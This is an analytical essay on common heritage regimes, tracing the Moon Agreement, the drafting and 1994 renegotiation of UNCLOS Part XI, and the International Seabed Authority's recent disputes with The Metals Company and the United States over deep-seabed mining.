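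No government asked for a freeze on mining like the one in Antarctica. Riordan and colleagues report that most non-Western countries demanded safeguards against first-come, first-served access to resources, but their detailed examples come from Russia, Belarus and China. All seven observer organisations were based in Europe or the United States. The study therefore provides little evidence of what most poor countries want, and it covers opening positions that governments may since have changed.

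The working group has been drafting non-binding recommended principles, with disputed words in square brackets. In May 2025, UNOOSA's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* bracketed even the phrase "the province of all humankind", which is adapted from the Outer Space Treaty. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes another disputed sentence from the October 2025 draft, which would declare that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. The sentence is almost identical to the clause in the Artemis Accords. If states accepted it by consensus, a UN committee that includes China and Russia would have approved the American position.

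In its latest decision, in April 2026, the subcommittee endorsed the group's plan without objection. The group's chair, Steven Freeland, said in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Outer Space* that he and his deputy would send governments a consolidated draft by early September. The group planned to hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and hoped to reach consensus by 2027.

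### Common heritage or unknown terms

One explanation for the Moon Agreement's failure is that powerful states will not accept common heritage at all. The 2020 executive order and Reagan's rejection of both treaties that used the phrase support this explanation. But the United States voted for the principle at the UN in 1970, and most governments, including many industrial ones, later accepted the phrase in UNCLOS, once the treaty's terms suited them.

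The other explanation is that states would have had to sign the agreement before they knew its terms. The Space Studies Institute, which wanted to build things in space from lunar materials, opposed a hasty signature in its *SSI Newsletters* (1980) because important provisions were unclear even to experts in international law. Ratiner likewise told senators that the United States should refuse to sign until COPUOS had defined common heritage in a separate protocol.

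Yet vagueness alone doesn't deter states from joining a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty's promise to benefit all countries was also vague, and states joined it in large numbers. But that treaty didn't oblige anyone to negotiate about money, whereas the Moon Agreement committed its parties to bargain later over the proceeds. The seabed draft gave American companies and senators an example of such a bargain, and they strongly disliked it. When a senator asked Ratiner whether the State Department could obtain a good definition of common heritage, he answered "No". He was sure he knew how the bargaining would end, so the uncertainty was not really his objection.

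The second explanation is therefore better, but only with that addition. The gap in Article 11 did so much damage because opponents could assume the seabed rules would fill it. If the drafters had specified votes weighted by investment, as Galloway's comparison with Inmarsat suggested, they might have divided the opposition. Mark Hopkins, a leader of the L5 Society, himself proposed such votes as a compromise. But weighted votes might have driven developing countries away, since they were pressing for one vote per country in the seabed talks. A treaty that promised to share AI profits on terms to be settled later would have the same weakness, because companies and governments would judge it by the worst existing precedent.

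Neither explanation accounts for the many developing countries that stayed out, although the agreement promised them a share of the benefits and required almost nothing of them. They probably saw little point in joining without the space powers. Only parties would have to share the benefits of mining, and none of them was in a position to mine.

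## The deep seabed: from Malta's proposal to the 1994 renegotiation

The seabed rules were still a draft when Ratiner held them up as a warning for the Moon. After fifteen years of argument, states finished them in 1982 as Part XI of UNCLOS, the most ambitious attempt so far to manage a resource on behalf of mankind. The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join. In 1994 negotiators rewrote most of Part XI's economic rules to bring those countries in, even though nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

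### Pardo's speech

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, addressed a committee of the UN General Assembly for more than three hours, according to Buttigieg's *Arvid Pardo* (2016). Malta had been independent for three years and was the UN's second-smallest member. Pardo had spent much of the Second World War in Italian and German prisons for organising groups to help the Allies, according to Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to his book *The Common Heritage* (1975). Before the speech, an American congressman had asked whether Malta was acting as a sounding board for the British. Pardo denied that it was.

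The idea of the seabed as a common heritage predates Pardo's speech. Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne (2002), in *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, trace it to nineteenth-century jurists and quote President Johnson, who in 1966 called the ocean floor "the legacy of all human beings". Pardo put the idea on the General Assembly's agenda, together with a plan for an international agency.

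Pardo took many of his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero, an American mining engineer. He told the morning session that, at the 1960 rate of world consumption, nodules in the Pacific contained enough copper for 6,000 years, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land, enough nickel for 150,000 years, compared with 100, and enough cobalt for 200,000 years, compared with 40 (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). Mero thought companies could mine and process nodules for $28.50 a ton and recover metal worth $40 to $100.

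These numbers were much too optimistic. The copper figure doesn't fit Pardo's own tonnage, since 7.9 billion tons spread over 6,000 years is about 1.3 million tons a year, and the world was already using over four million tons a year. A huge tonnage on the ocean floor also didn't mean that anyone could bring it up at a profit. Pardo called commercial exploitation "imminent", but within four months the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, reported that most people in the industry expected prospects to stay highly uncertain for years, perhaps for one or two decades.

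Pardo's legal worry was better founded. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave coastal states rights over the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that to wherever they could exploit it. Each country's shelf would therefore grow as technology improved. Some lawyers held that coastal states had in effect already divided up the whole ocean floor, so the owner of a tiny island such as Clipperton would control a vast area around it. Pardo predicted a scramble for the seabed worse than the colonial one for Africa and Asia. He also feared that the great powers would install missiles and submarine-tracking devices there.

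He proposed a special agency with broad powers to regulate all activity on the deep ocean floor, acting "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries". He did not want the UN itself to run it because he thought countries with the technology were unlikely to accept a body in which small states had the same voting power as the United States or the Soviet Union.

### The 1970 declaration and the new economic order

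The General Assembly set up a committee to study the seabed, and its members soon disagreed. In 1968 the Soviet bloc voted against requesting a study of international machinery, which it said would serve "imperialist monopolies". A year later the Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to call on states not to exploit the deep seabed until a regime existed. Most industrial states opposed the resolution, and the United States maintained that it was not binding.

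In December 1970 the Assembly adopted the Declaration of Principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The Declaration called the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. It provided for a treaty that would govern all mining and share the benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries.

Governments could agree on this because it left open who would mine and who would decide. They still disagreed about whether it allowed mining before the treaty was ready. Developing countries argued that it didn't, and the United States answered that mining remained a lawful use of the high seas.

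American policy was fairly generous at this stage. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed that all countries give up their claims to seabed resources in water deeper than 200 metres and pay "substantial mineral royalties" for international purposes, particularly aid to poor countries. A draft treaty followed in August. The magazine Resources called it the first real attempt to give substance to the concept of common heritage.

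The developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77 (founded in 1964), wanted more than royalties. The seabed talks ran alongside their campaign for a New International Economic Order, a programme that the General Assembly endorsed in 1974. It called for better prices for raw materials, easier access to technology and a larger say in international institutions. The seabed looked like the ideal place to start because no country owned it. For the same reason, American negotiators feared that any concession there would set a precedent for every other economic negotiation.

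When the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in December 1973, the Group of 77 wanted an international authority to do all the mining through its own company, or possibly through joint ventures. Several industrial states instead wanted companies to mine under licences from an agency with little discretion and voting rules that gave those states an effective veto. Canada and Australia feared cheap nodules because they exported the same metals from mines on land. Malta had a new government with different priorities, and Pardo was no longer on its delegation.

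In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed a compromise in which private companies and the international company would both mine the seabed. The United States would help finance the international company and provide it with technology. Kissinger also accepted a later conference to review the system. The negotiators adopted this structure, but with details that a later American government would reject.

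### How the 1982 system was meant to work

UNCLOS gives the International Seabed Authority control of all mining in the Area. Every member has one vote in the Authority's Assembly, and a Council of 36 states approves mining plans. Half the Council's seats go to four large consumers of the metals found in the Area, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters of the same metals, and six developing states with particular needs, such as landlocked or very populous ones. The other eighteen seats are allocated to balance the regions fairly.

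Under Part XI, the Enterprise would mine for the Authority, while companies and state agencies could mine under contract if a member state sponsored them. Lawyers call this the parallel system, and its main feature is a rule for dividing mine sites.

Suppose a Japanese company, sponsored by Japan, has surveyed 150,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. It must propose an area big and rich enough for two mines, split it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hand over all its data on both. Part A might be larger, and part B might have richer nodules. The Authority has 45 days to choose a part, or up to 90 if it wants an expert's opinion. If the Authority chooses B, that part is reserved for the Enterprise or developing states, and the company can get a contract only for A.

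The company has good reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which part it will keep, as when one person cuts a cake and another picks a slice. The Authority gets a surveyed site without paying for the survey. But a site is worth little to an organisation with no money or equipment, so Part XI provided for both.

The members, in proportion to their UN budget contributions, would lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its borrowing for the other half. The United States then paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget, so for a $1 billion mine it would have lent about $125 million and guaranteed the same amount.

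Companies also had to promise to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy anything equally good on the open market. They owed the same to any developing state that wanted to mine a reserved site. The promise lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. It also covered technology a company had licensed from others, and the company had to get the owner's written agreement.

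Production limits were meant to address a danger Pardo had mentioned in 1967, that seabed metal could push down prices and ruin countries that depended on metal exports. According to a UN record, one delegation said at the conference's 1975 session that the Authority's main job was to prevent irreparable damage to these countries' economies. Part XI therefore set a production ceiling for the first decades of mining, tied to the growth of world demand for nickel. The ceiling included all the growth in the five years before the first mine opened and 60 percent of the growth after that.

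If demand started at 700,000 tonnes and grew by 3 percent a year, it would rise by about 111,000 tonnes in the five years before mining began and by another 129,000 by the fifth year of mining. The ceiling for that year would be 111,000 plus 60 percent of 129,000, or about 189,000 tonnes, of which the first 38,000 belonged to the Enterprise.

Fifteen years after commercial mining started, a review conference would examine whether the system had worked. If the conference did not reach agreement within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them. Existing contracts would keep their terms, but a state that opposed the amendments could avoid them only by leaving UNCLOS.

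### The American objections

The conference adopted UNCLOS on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Britain and West Germany abstained. In July President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not sign because he objected to Part XI. He accepted most of the rest of the treaty, and in 1983 he said the United States would still follow its rules on navigation.

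Reagan had set out his conditions in January 1982, and the case for them was serious. An American company would have to find two mine sites and give one to a competitor that was exempt from taxes. The company's government would lend that competitor money interest-free, and the company might have to sell it technology. Few investors would risk a billion dollars on those terms. Even if the mines succeeded, the production ceiling would limit their output. The ceiling would protect existing producers, including rich Canada, at the expense of everyone who bought metal, poor countries among them.

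The Americans also objected to how the Authority would make decisions and share revenue. The United States would be the largest contributor but could not block a decision unless its allies also opposed it, while the Soviet bloc was guaranteed three seats on the Council. The Authority could share revenue with peoples who had not yet gained independence, and Washington took this to include national liberation movements it regarded as terrorists.

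The review conference raised the hardest problem, because an amendment could bind the United States without the consent of the Senate, which must approve treaties. A government has good reason to reject a clause that lets others replace the terms it accepted. The complaint about technology was weaker, since Part XI required a sale only at a fair price and only where the market had failed to supply the technology. But a company could reasonably fear a long dispute over the price.

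The Group of 77 could fall back on its argument that an equal right to mine was of little use without the means to exercise it. It could also point out that Kissinger had offered financing, technology and a review. But he had not agreed to these particular terms.

### Mining laws outside the treaty

The United States had prepared an alternative before Reagan took office. In June 1980 President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which treats mining as a freedom of the high seas and disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed. It lets a federal agency license American companies to explore and, from 1988, to mine. Congress presented it as a temporary measure until a satisfactory treaty came into force, but it remains law, and American licensing since 2025 has relied on it.

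Congress also taxed any future seabed mining at 0.75 percent of the metal's value and set up a fund that could pay whatever a treaty required. The tax lapsed after ten years without raising anything. Still, the tax supports Wolfrum's observation that even the states hoping to mine accepted some duty to share.

Developing countries considered such laws illegal. Satya Nandan of Fiji, chairman of the Group of 77, had told the conference in 1978 that the 1970 Declaration ruled out unilateral legislation. The American ambassador, Elliot Richardson, rejected this. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union passed laws of their own between 1980 and 1985.

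The Western states then coordinated their claims. France, West Germany, Britain and the United States signed an agreement in September 1982 on resolving overlaps between their companies' sites. Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands joined them in a broader understanding in 1984. That year the United States also licensed four consortia to explore the Pacific. The commission preparing for the Authority declared claims made outside UNCLOS "wholly illegal".

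The two camps overlapped. In 1982 the conference had also promised to protect "pioneer investors" who had already spent heavily on exploration, and in 1987 France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union registered sites with the preparatory commission. France and Japan were preparing to mine under UNCLOS while keeping their arrangements with the Americans. Neither route led to a mine, because metal prices were too low and a company whose title to a site was rejected by many countries would have struggled to borrow.

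### The 1994 Agreement, change by change

By 1990 both sides had reasons to reopen Part XI. The Cold War was ending, many developing countries had turned towards markets, and commercial mining looked decades away. In July of that year, according to the United Nations, the Secretary-General began informal consultations on the industrial countries' difficulties with Part XI. Nandan, by then a UN under-secretary-general, initiated them and later chaired the group that negotiated the new text. UNCLOS received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, which meant it would come into force a year later. Nearly all its members would be developing countries, few of them able to pay for the Authority.

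The negotiators called the result an agreement on "implementing" Part XI, but it changed much of that part. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) contains the main changes and prevails over Part XI where the two conflict.

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members lend or guarantee the full cost of its first mine | No duty to fund it; it must begin with joint ventures, and the Authority's secretariat does its work until then |
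| Reserved sites | For the Enterprise or developing states | Kept, but the company that gave up a site gets the first offer of a joint venture there, and may apply for it if the Enterprise leaves it unused for at least fifteen years |
| Technology | Companies must sell it if the market fails | The Enterprise and developing states buy it or get it through joint ventures; the Authority may ask companies and their governments to help |
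| Production | A ceiling tied to demand for nickel | No ceiling; world trade rules apply, including those on subsidies |
| Countries that mine the same metals on land | Compensation or other assistance | Assistance for developing countries from the Authority's surplus mining income and voluntary gifts |
| Payments by companies | $500,000 to apply, $1 million a year from the start of the contract, then royalties or a profit share at fixed rates | $250,000 to apply, no annual fee before production, and rates in line with mining on land |
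| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus on some subjects; otherwise two-thirds, unless a majority in any chamber is opposed |
| The Assembly | Sets general policy by itself | Needs a Council recommendation on money and on any subject that the Council also handles |
| Budget | No separate finance body | A Finance Committee that decides by consensus, with seats for the five largest contributors while members' dues fund the Authority |
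| Amendments | A review conference can impose them on a minority | No special conference procedure; the Council must first agree by consensus |

Even after the last change, an amendment that three-quarters of the parties ratify still binds the rest, but any Council member can now block it before it goes to the parties.

The chambers changed the balance of power most. The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a chamber of four states, and all the developing countries elected to the Council's remaining seats form a fourth. A majority of any chamber can block a decision. Three investors could therefore defeat a proposal to close an area to mining because of the risk of serious harm to the marine environment, even if the Council's other 33 members supported it. Without chambers, stopping the proposal would take thirteen votes. The developing countries can block decisions too, but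 they need a majority of a much larger group.

The rule for mining plans favours companies even more. Once the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. So two members of a four-state chamber can save a plan that the other 34 Council members want to reject.

### Who joined, and what they had joined

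The UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. States began applying it provisionally that November, when UNCLOS came into force, so the original Part XI never operated. Germany and Australia joined in October 1994, Italy in 1995, France, Japan, China and the Netherlands in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The Agreement has at least 151 parties, according to the United Nations' status list, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*.

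The United States signed the Agreement, and President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate in October 1994. The Senate has never voted on them. If the United States joined, it could claim a consumers' seat on the Council that is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when UNCLOS came into force.

Nandan and colleagues consider the compromise a success that opened the way to universal membership. They say the Agreement removed the most troublesome parts of Part XI while still letting the international community benefit from a tax on mining. Nandan was defending his own work, but he had also led the Group of 77, and some of the treaty's earliest supporters agreed with him. Mexico, the third state to ratify UNCLOS, told the UN General Assembly that it was satisfied with the result.

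Buttigieg disagrees, arguing that the Agreement set aside the philosophy behind common heritage for political reasons. Egede and Charles likewise conclude that the principle emerged "watered down", even though the Agreement reaffirms it. The Agreement's preamble, as reproduced by EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, cites "market-oriented approaches" among the reasons for the change. In *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, Galindo (2026) argues that the notion's meaning has shifted with the ideas around it, from the New International Economic Order to the free market.

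The critics are right that developing countries lost the money and technology that might have let them take part in mining as equals, as they had wanted. They kept the reserved sites, a claim to a share of the revenue and the rule that nobody may mine without the Authority's permission. This is close to what the industrial countries had been willing to offer all along. Common heritage lost much but not all of its redistributive content.

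The Agreement looks less like a betrayal when measured against Pardo's ideas. He had expected from the start that countries with the technology would reject equal voting, and the chambers address that problem. His larger defeat came earlier, with the 1982 text. Buttigieg notes that Malta's draft treaty covered fish as well as minerals, and required coastal states to contribute to the international community from their 200-mile zones. The 1982 text confined common heritage to minerals in the Area and left the resources nearer shore, including most of the accessible oil and gas, to coastal states. Many developing countries with long coastlines had pressed for this.

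The claim that the compromise saved the regime is broadly convincing, though slightly too strong. France, Japan and other pioneer investors were already working within the UNCLOS system, so it would probably have survived in some form. But without the Agreement, it would have had few members able to finance the Enterprise or provide the promised interest-free loans. Developing countries gave up these promises in exchange for a system that nearly every industrial state accepted, though the United States, whose objections had shaped most of the changes, did not join.

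## The International Seabed Authority at work and the American challenge

The 1994 compromise brought nearly every industrial state into the International Seabed Authority, but the Authority has never had a mine to regulate. It has spent three decades awarding exploration contracts and negotiating rules. Since 2025 the United States, which never joined, has been processing applications to mine the same seabed under American law. The most advanced application comes from a company whose subsidiaries hold contracts with the Authority.

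### Who decides in Kingston

The Assembly, made up of all the members, sets general policy and approves the budget and any mining rules, but many members don't attend. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records delegates from 85 of the 172 members at the July 2026 Assembly. Forty-nine members were at least two years behind with their dues, for which a state can lose its vote, and six of those had never paid anything.

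The 36-member Council handles most of the Authority's work, which includes negotiating the mining rules, awarding contracts and supervising the companies that hold them. The Authority's members still keep a place on it for the United States. In July they elected Italy to a seat for large consumers of metals on the understanding that it would step aside if the Americans joined.

The Council relies on the Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members it elects, for expert advice. The Commission examines applications, reviews contractors' annual reports and assesses environmental harm. It meets largely in private, partly because applications contain commercial secrets.

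A company also needs a member state to sponsor it. The sponsor must pass laws to control the company and take reasonable care that it follows the rules. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a sponsor is liable for damage only if its own failure to take such care caused the damage.

Negotiations continue over how close the tie between sponsor and company must be. Under one view, the company need only be subject to the sponsor's laws, while under another, the test is who owns and directs it. The difference is important for Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people (the Authority and the tribunal now call it Naoero), because it sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company.

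### One contractor's path, and the vote that would follow

That subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), applied to explore part of the reserved seabed. The Commission reviewed the application, the Council approved it, and on 22 July 2011 NORI signed a fifteen-year contract to explore for nodules. A site set aside to help poor countries mine therefore went to a foreign-owned company sponsored by a poor country.

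In January 2026 NORI applied for an extension. Under the 1994 Agreement a contractor can get up to five more years if it has tried in good faith to follow its plan but circumstances beyond its control kept it from preparing to mine, or if market conditions do not yet justify mining. The Commission recommended the extension. When the Council took it up in July, Greenpeace questioned NORI's good faith because its exploration data had gone into The Metals Company's application to the American government. On 20 July the Council approved the full five years for NORI, along with one German and one Chinese extension, according to the Pacific news service PINA.

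An application to mine would take the same route, from sponsor to Commission to Council, but the Council would have much less freedom than this suggests. If all 41 members of the Commission voted, 21 votes in favour would be enough to send a mining plan to the Council with a recommendation to approve it. If all 36 Council members then voted, rejecting the plan would take at least 24 votes, including a majority in each of the four chambers. If the Council did nothing, the plan would normally count as approved after sixty days.

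| Decision | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rules for mining | Consensus in the Council, then approval by the Assembly |
| Approve a plan that the Commission recommends | Approval follows unless two-thirds of the Council, with a majority in every chamber, votes against |
| Approve a plan that the Commission does not recommend | Two-thirds of the Council, with no chamber's majority against |
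| Adopt rules for sharing revenue | Consensus in the Council, then approval by the Assembly |

A single Council member can thus hold up the rules for mining, while a small minority can keep a particular mining application from being rejected. The 1994 negotiators wanted to assure investors that politics would not block a sound application. As a result, the rules and the experts who apply them matter far more than the final vote.

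### What three decades have delivered

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's figure of 21 contracts is probably the number of contractors. The holders include state bodies from China, Germany and South Korea as well as private firms. Each holder has an exclusive site, so rivals have explored the same ocean for years without fighting over it.

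Contractors must also train people from developing countries, and eleven contractors offered places in the latest reporting period. Their surveys feed a database called DeepData, which has added a good deal to knowledge of the deep ocean floor, though the quality is uneven. The Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council in July that some contractors had done excellent science but that many had not explained how their studies would help predict the effects of mining. Scientists attending as observers warned that differences in sampling could leave large gaps.

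There has been no commercial mining, so the Authority has collected no royalties to share. Many contractors are now spending much less than they planned. They told Eriksen that the missing rules were to blame, but that explanation suits them.

The Enterprise, the Authority's mining arm, has an interim director-general, Eden Charles, and a budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028 together. Members have not set up the Economic Planning Commission, which is supposed to design help for developing countries whose mines would suffer from seabed competition. In July the Council again failed to agree on how to elect it.

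### The two-year rule and the unfinished Mining Code

The Authority adopted rules on exploring for nodules in 2000, and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. Its Mining Code still lacks rules for commercial mining (exploitation). In June 2021 Nauru tried to speed up their adoption by invoking a clause of the 1994 Agreement.

Under the clause, a state can notify the Council that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, and the Council then has two years to finish the rules. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the treaty and any rules it has adopted provisionally. Some governments think this compels the Council to approve the plan, while others argue that a duty to consider a plan would be pointless without the power to reject it.

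The deadline passed in July 2023. The Council declared that mining should not begin without rules and set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. Nauru complained to the 2026 Assembly that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". The clause remains available, but The Metals Company has turned to American law instead of testing it.

The draft is delayed partly because the subject is difficult. Nobody has run a commercial mine at these depths, and the draft has to cover inspections, royalties, monopolies, the rights of nearby coastal states and limits on noise and sediment. Some governments want miners to pay for environmental damage that would otherwise fall on everyone else. As one observer put it, "How can we quantify what we do not yet know?" The Council also had only two sessions of about two weeks each in 2026, and China has asked for a third session every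 year.

The other cause is disagreement about whether to finish the rules. China, Japan and Nauru want them soon. France and Germany support a pause on mining, and both won new Council terms in July. Because the Council needs consensus to adopt the rules, either country could block them for as long as it considered the text inadequate. Their concerns about the draft may be sincere, but delay also gives them the pause they want. Germany's renewal of its own exploration contract is less contradictory than it looks, because exploration produces the data that supporters of a pause want.

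### A fund without an income

Members are meanwhile discussing how to share money they do not yet have. The Finance Committee has studied two methods. One would distribute the Authority's surplus directly among states. The other would put it into a common heritage fund, which would pay states whose applications it approved.

Ghana, Trinidad and Tobago, and Antigua and Barbuda welcomed a concept note on the fund. Costa Rica, Brazil and Jamaica insisted that work on it should not rule out other methods. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation with observer status, pointed out that applying for a grant could feel very different from receiving a share by right. States had the same argument over aid and entitlement in the 1970s, and the fund as described is closer to aid. Its advantage is that it could concentrate small sums on useful projects instead of sending every government a trivial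 payment. The committee will compare the two methods for the Council in 2027.

The Authority may well have little money to share. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about an economic model in which mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn that year. South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax. On these figures, the Authority could not compensate these countries and still have money left to share.

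A campaign group chose to present these figures, and they depend on guesses about metal prices and output. Some of the loss would be a gain for buyers, who would pay less for metal, but most buyers are in richer countries than Congo. If the model is even roughly right, seabed mining could harm some of the countries that common heritage was meant to help.

### The American route

The Metals Company announced in March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session, that its American subsidiary would ask the United States for permission to mine. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In an executive order on 24 April, President Trump told federal agencies to speed up seabed mining permits on the American continental shelf and in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The order relies on the 1980 mining act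 for permits in those international areas.

Applications under the act go to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). According to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining*, the agency received an amended exploration application from the company on 27 July 2025. The company wants two areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico, and its applications for them have since proceeded separately.

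The company has applied only for an exploration licence for the area called USA-B. The area covers about 122,000 square kilometres, and the company estimates that it holds 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA's USA B Exploration License Application*. NOAA has certified the application, meaning it found that the company met the act's conditions for an applicant. Certification is a step towards a licence and does not itself allow any work at sea.

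On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over the certification. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, says NOAA published neither the environmental studies nor the evidence that the company qualified. The groups argue that NOAA broke the act's rules on public participation. The court could rule for them without deciding whether the United States may license mining in the Area, and NOAA could then publish the documents and try again.

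USA-A is the more important case because the company has asked for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. NOAA found this application complete on 28 April 2026, as Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* reports, and scheduled a public hearing for 13 October. The company said in November it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had apparently not announced a decision by early December.

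The United States also awarded its first seabed mining exploration leases in November 2026, but these are in American waters. Under UNCLOS, a coastal state controls the minerals on its continental shelf, so the Authority has no jurisdiction over these leases. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. Environmental groups oppose these leases too.

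In the Area, the applications made outside the Authority's system overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites. Charles told the Council that Ambassador Pardo would be turning in his grave if these sites were lost. The loss would be practical as well as symbolic for the Enterprise, since the reserved sites are almost its only asset.

### The inquiry and the tribunal's orders

The Council first looked into its own contractors. In July 2025 it asked the secretary-general to get more information from those at risk of breaking their contracts, which require them to accept the Authority's control of mining in the Area. She wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and each reported no problem. NORI added that the request exceeded the Authority's powers. In March the Commission singled out NORI and its sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, for closer attention.

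NORI asked the Commission to explain its questions and their legal basis, and the chair answered that the Commission was not in session. On 5 June both companies sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the first such dispute the Chamber had heard, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

The companies wanted the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it had decided the case, and the Authority wanted it to reject every request. In unanimous interim orders on 18 July, the Chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to explain its procedures and questions so that NORI could answer properly. The parallel order concerned Tonga Offshore Mining. As ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) explains, UNCLOS bars the judges from second-guessing how the Authority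 uses its discretion, but they held that they could check whether it followed fair procedures.

The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as a victory for the rule of law. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stressed that they did not prejudge the case. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads them as preserving the Authority's power to supervise while limiting how it may do so, and this reading fits the text best. The company failed to stop the inquiry but slowed it. The Council has given the Commission until its July 2027 session to provide the companies with the information. NOAA will probably have decided on the mining permit by then.

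### Whether the Americans are breaking the law

American delegates attend the Authority's meetings as observers, and in July they set out their government's position. In their view, Part XI is a contract binding only UNCLOS members, while the freedom of the high seas is older customary law that applies to everyone. They said that they still wanted the Authority to finish workable rules, and that long delays or a broad moratorium would leave control of important minerals in too few hands.

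The Authority and most of its members hold that the Authority has exclusive control over mining in the Area and that no state may authorise mining there on its own. The arguments over custom set out earlier suggest that they have a good case, but no court has ruled on it.

Carvalho therefore proposed that the Assembly ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion. The first question she drafted was whether the ban on appropriating the seabed had become customary law. The American act already disclaims sovereignty over the seabed, so this question is easier than whether a non-member may take the minerals without claiming the seabed itself. China suggested asking directly whether a non-member breaks international law by acting alone.

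Another draft question was whether members must refuse to recognise anyone's rights to metal from unauthorised mining. Such a duty could matter more in practice than a ruling against Washington, because a mining company needs ships, insurers, smelters and customers, many of them in countries that belong to the Authority. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, suggested blacklisting companies involved in unlawful mining and warned governments not to use the wait for an opinion as an excuse to do nothing at home.

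Russia supported the request, and China and many others supported it in principle, but the Assembly did not reach consensus. Singapore complained that the draft had come too late for members to refine the questions, and several governments wanted member states, not the secretariat, to write them. Antigua and Barbuda feared that a narrow answer could weaken the Authority. UNCLOS would have allowed a vote, but members preferred to continue discussions, with Malta collecting proposals for 2027. Their caution is understandable because an unfavourable opinion would be hard to undo, but the delay means that the United States may issue its first permit before any court has advised on whether it is lawful.

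### Secrecy and closeness to industry

Campaigners have long accused the Authority of working behind closed doors. At the July session the Council passed several decisions in its last hour that it had never discussed in open session, including the one on possible breaches of contract. Delegates had settled them in long private meetings. Criticism also comes from inside the Authority, where several governments backed the Finance Committee's concerns about getting information from the secretariat.

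Defenders can answer that contractors' data are commercially valuable and that governments compromise more readily in private. Campaign groups can attend and speak at the open meetings, and the Council now wants contractors with poor records named every year. These are fair points about particular documents and negotiations, but they don't explain why a decision already agreed in private could not have been debated in public for an hour.

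The charge that the Authority is too close to industry is harder to judge. Four contractors, including NORI, asked for observer status at the Assembly. Critics said that companies with money at stake should not sit alongside public-interest groups, while the African Group valued the contractors' practical knowledge but wanted safeguards. The Assembly gave the contractors seats at its 2027 public meetings, but not observer status. Openly labelled seats may be better than places in a sponsoring government's delegation, where a company's interest is harder to see.

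The Authority opened an inquiry into its best-known contractor, which it probably would not have done if the industry controlled it. The treaties provide stronger evidence of a bias towards mining. Under them, the Authority is supposed to regulate mining, earn money from it and eventually take part in it through the Enterprise, and the voting rules make it hard to reject any plan that the Commission recommends.

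UNCLOS provides one remedy, a general review of the regime every five years. According to Greenpeace, the last one was a decade ago. In July the African Group and many European and Latin American governments wanted to begin another, but China, India, Japan and Russia said it would distract from the mining rules, and the Assembly postponed it again. Postponing the review fails Buchanan and Keohane's test that an institution must follow its own procedures more clearly than the closed meetings do, because the review is mandatory.

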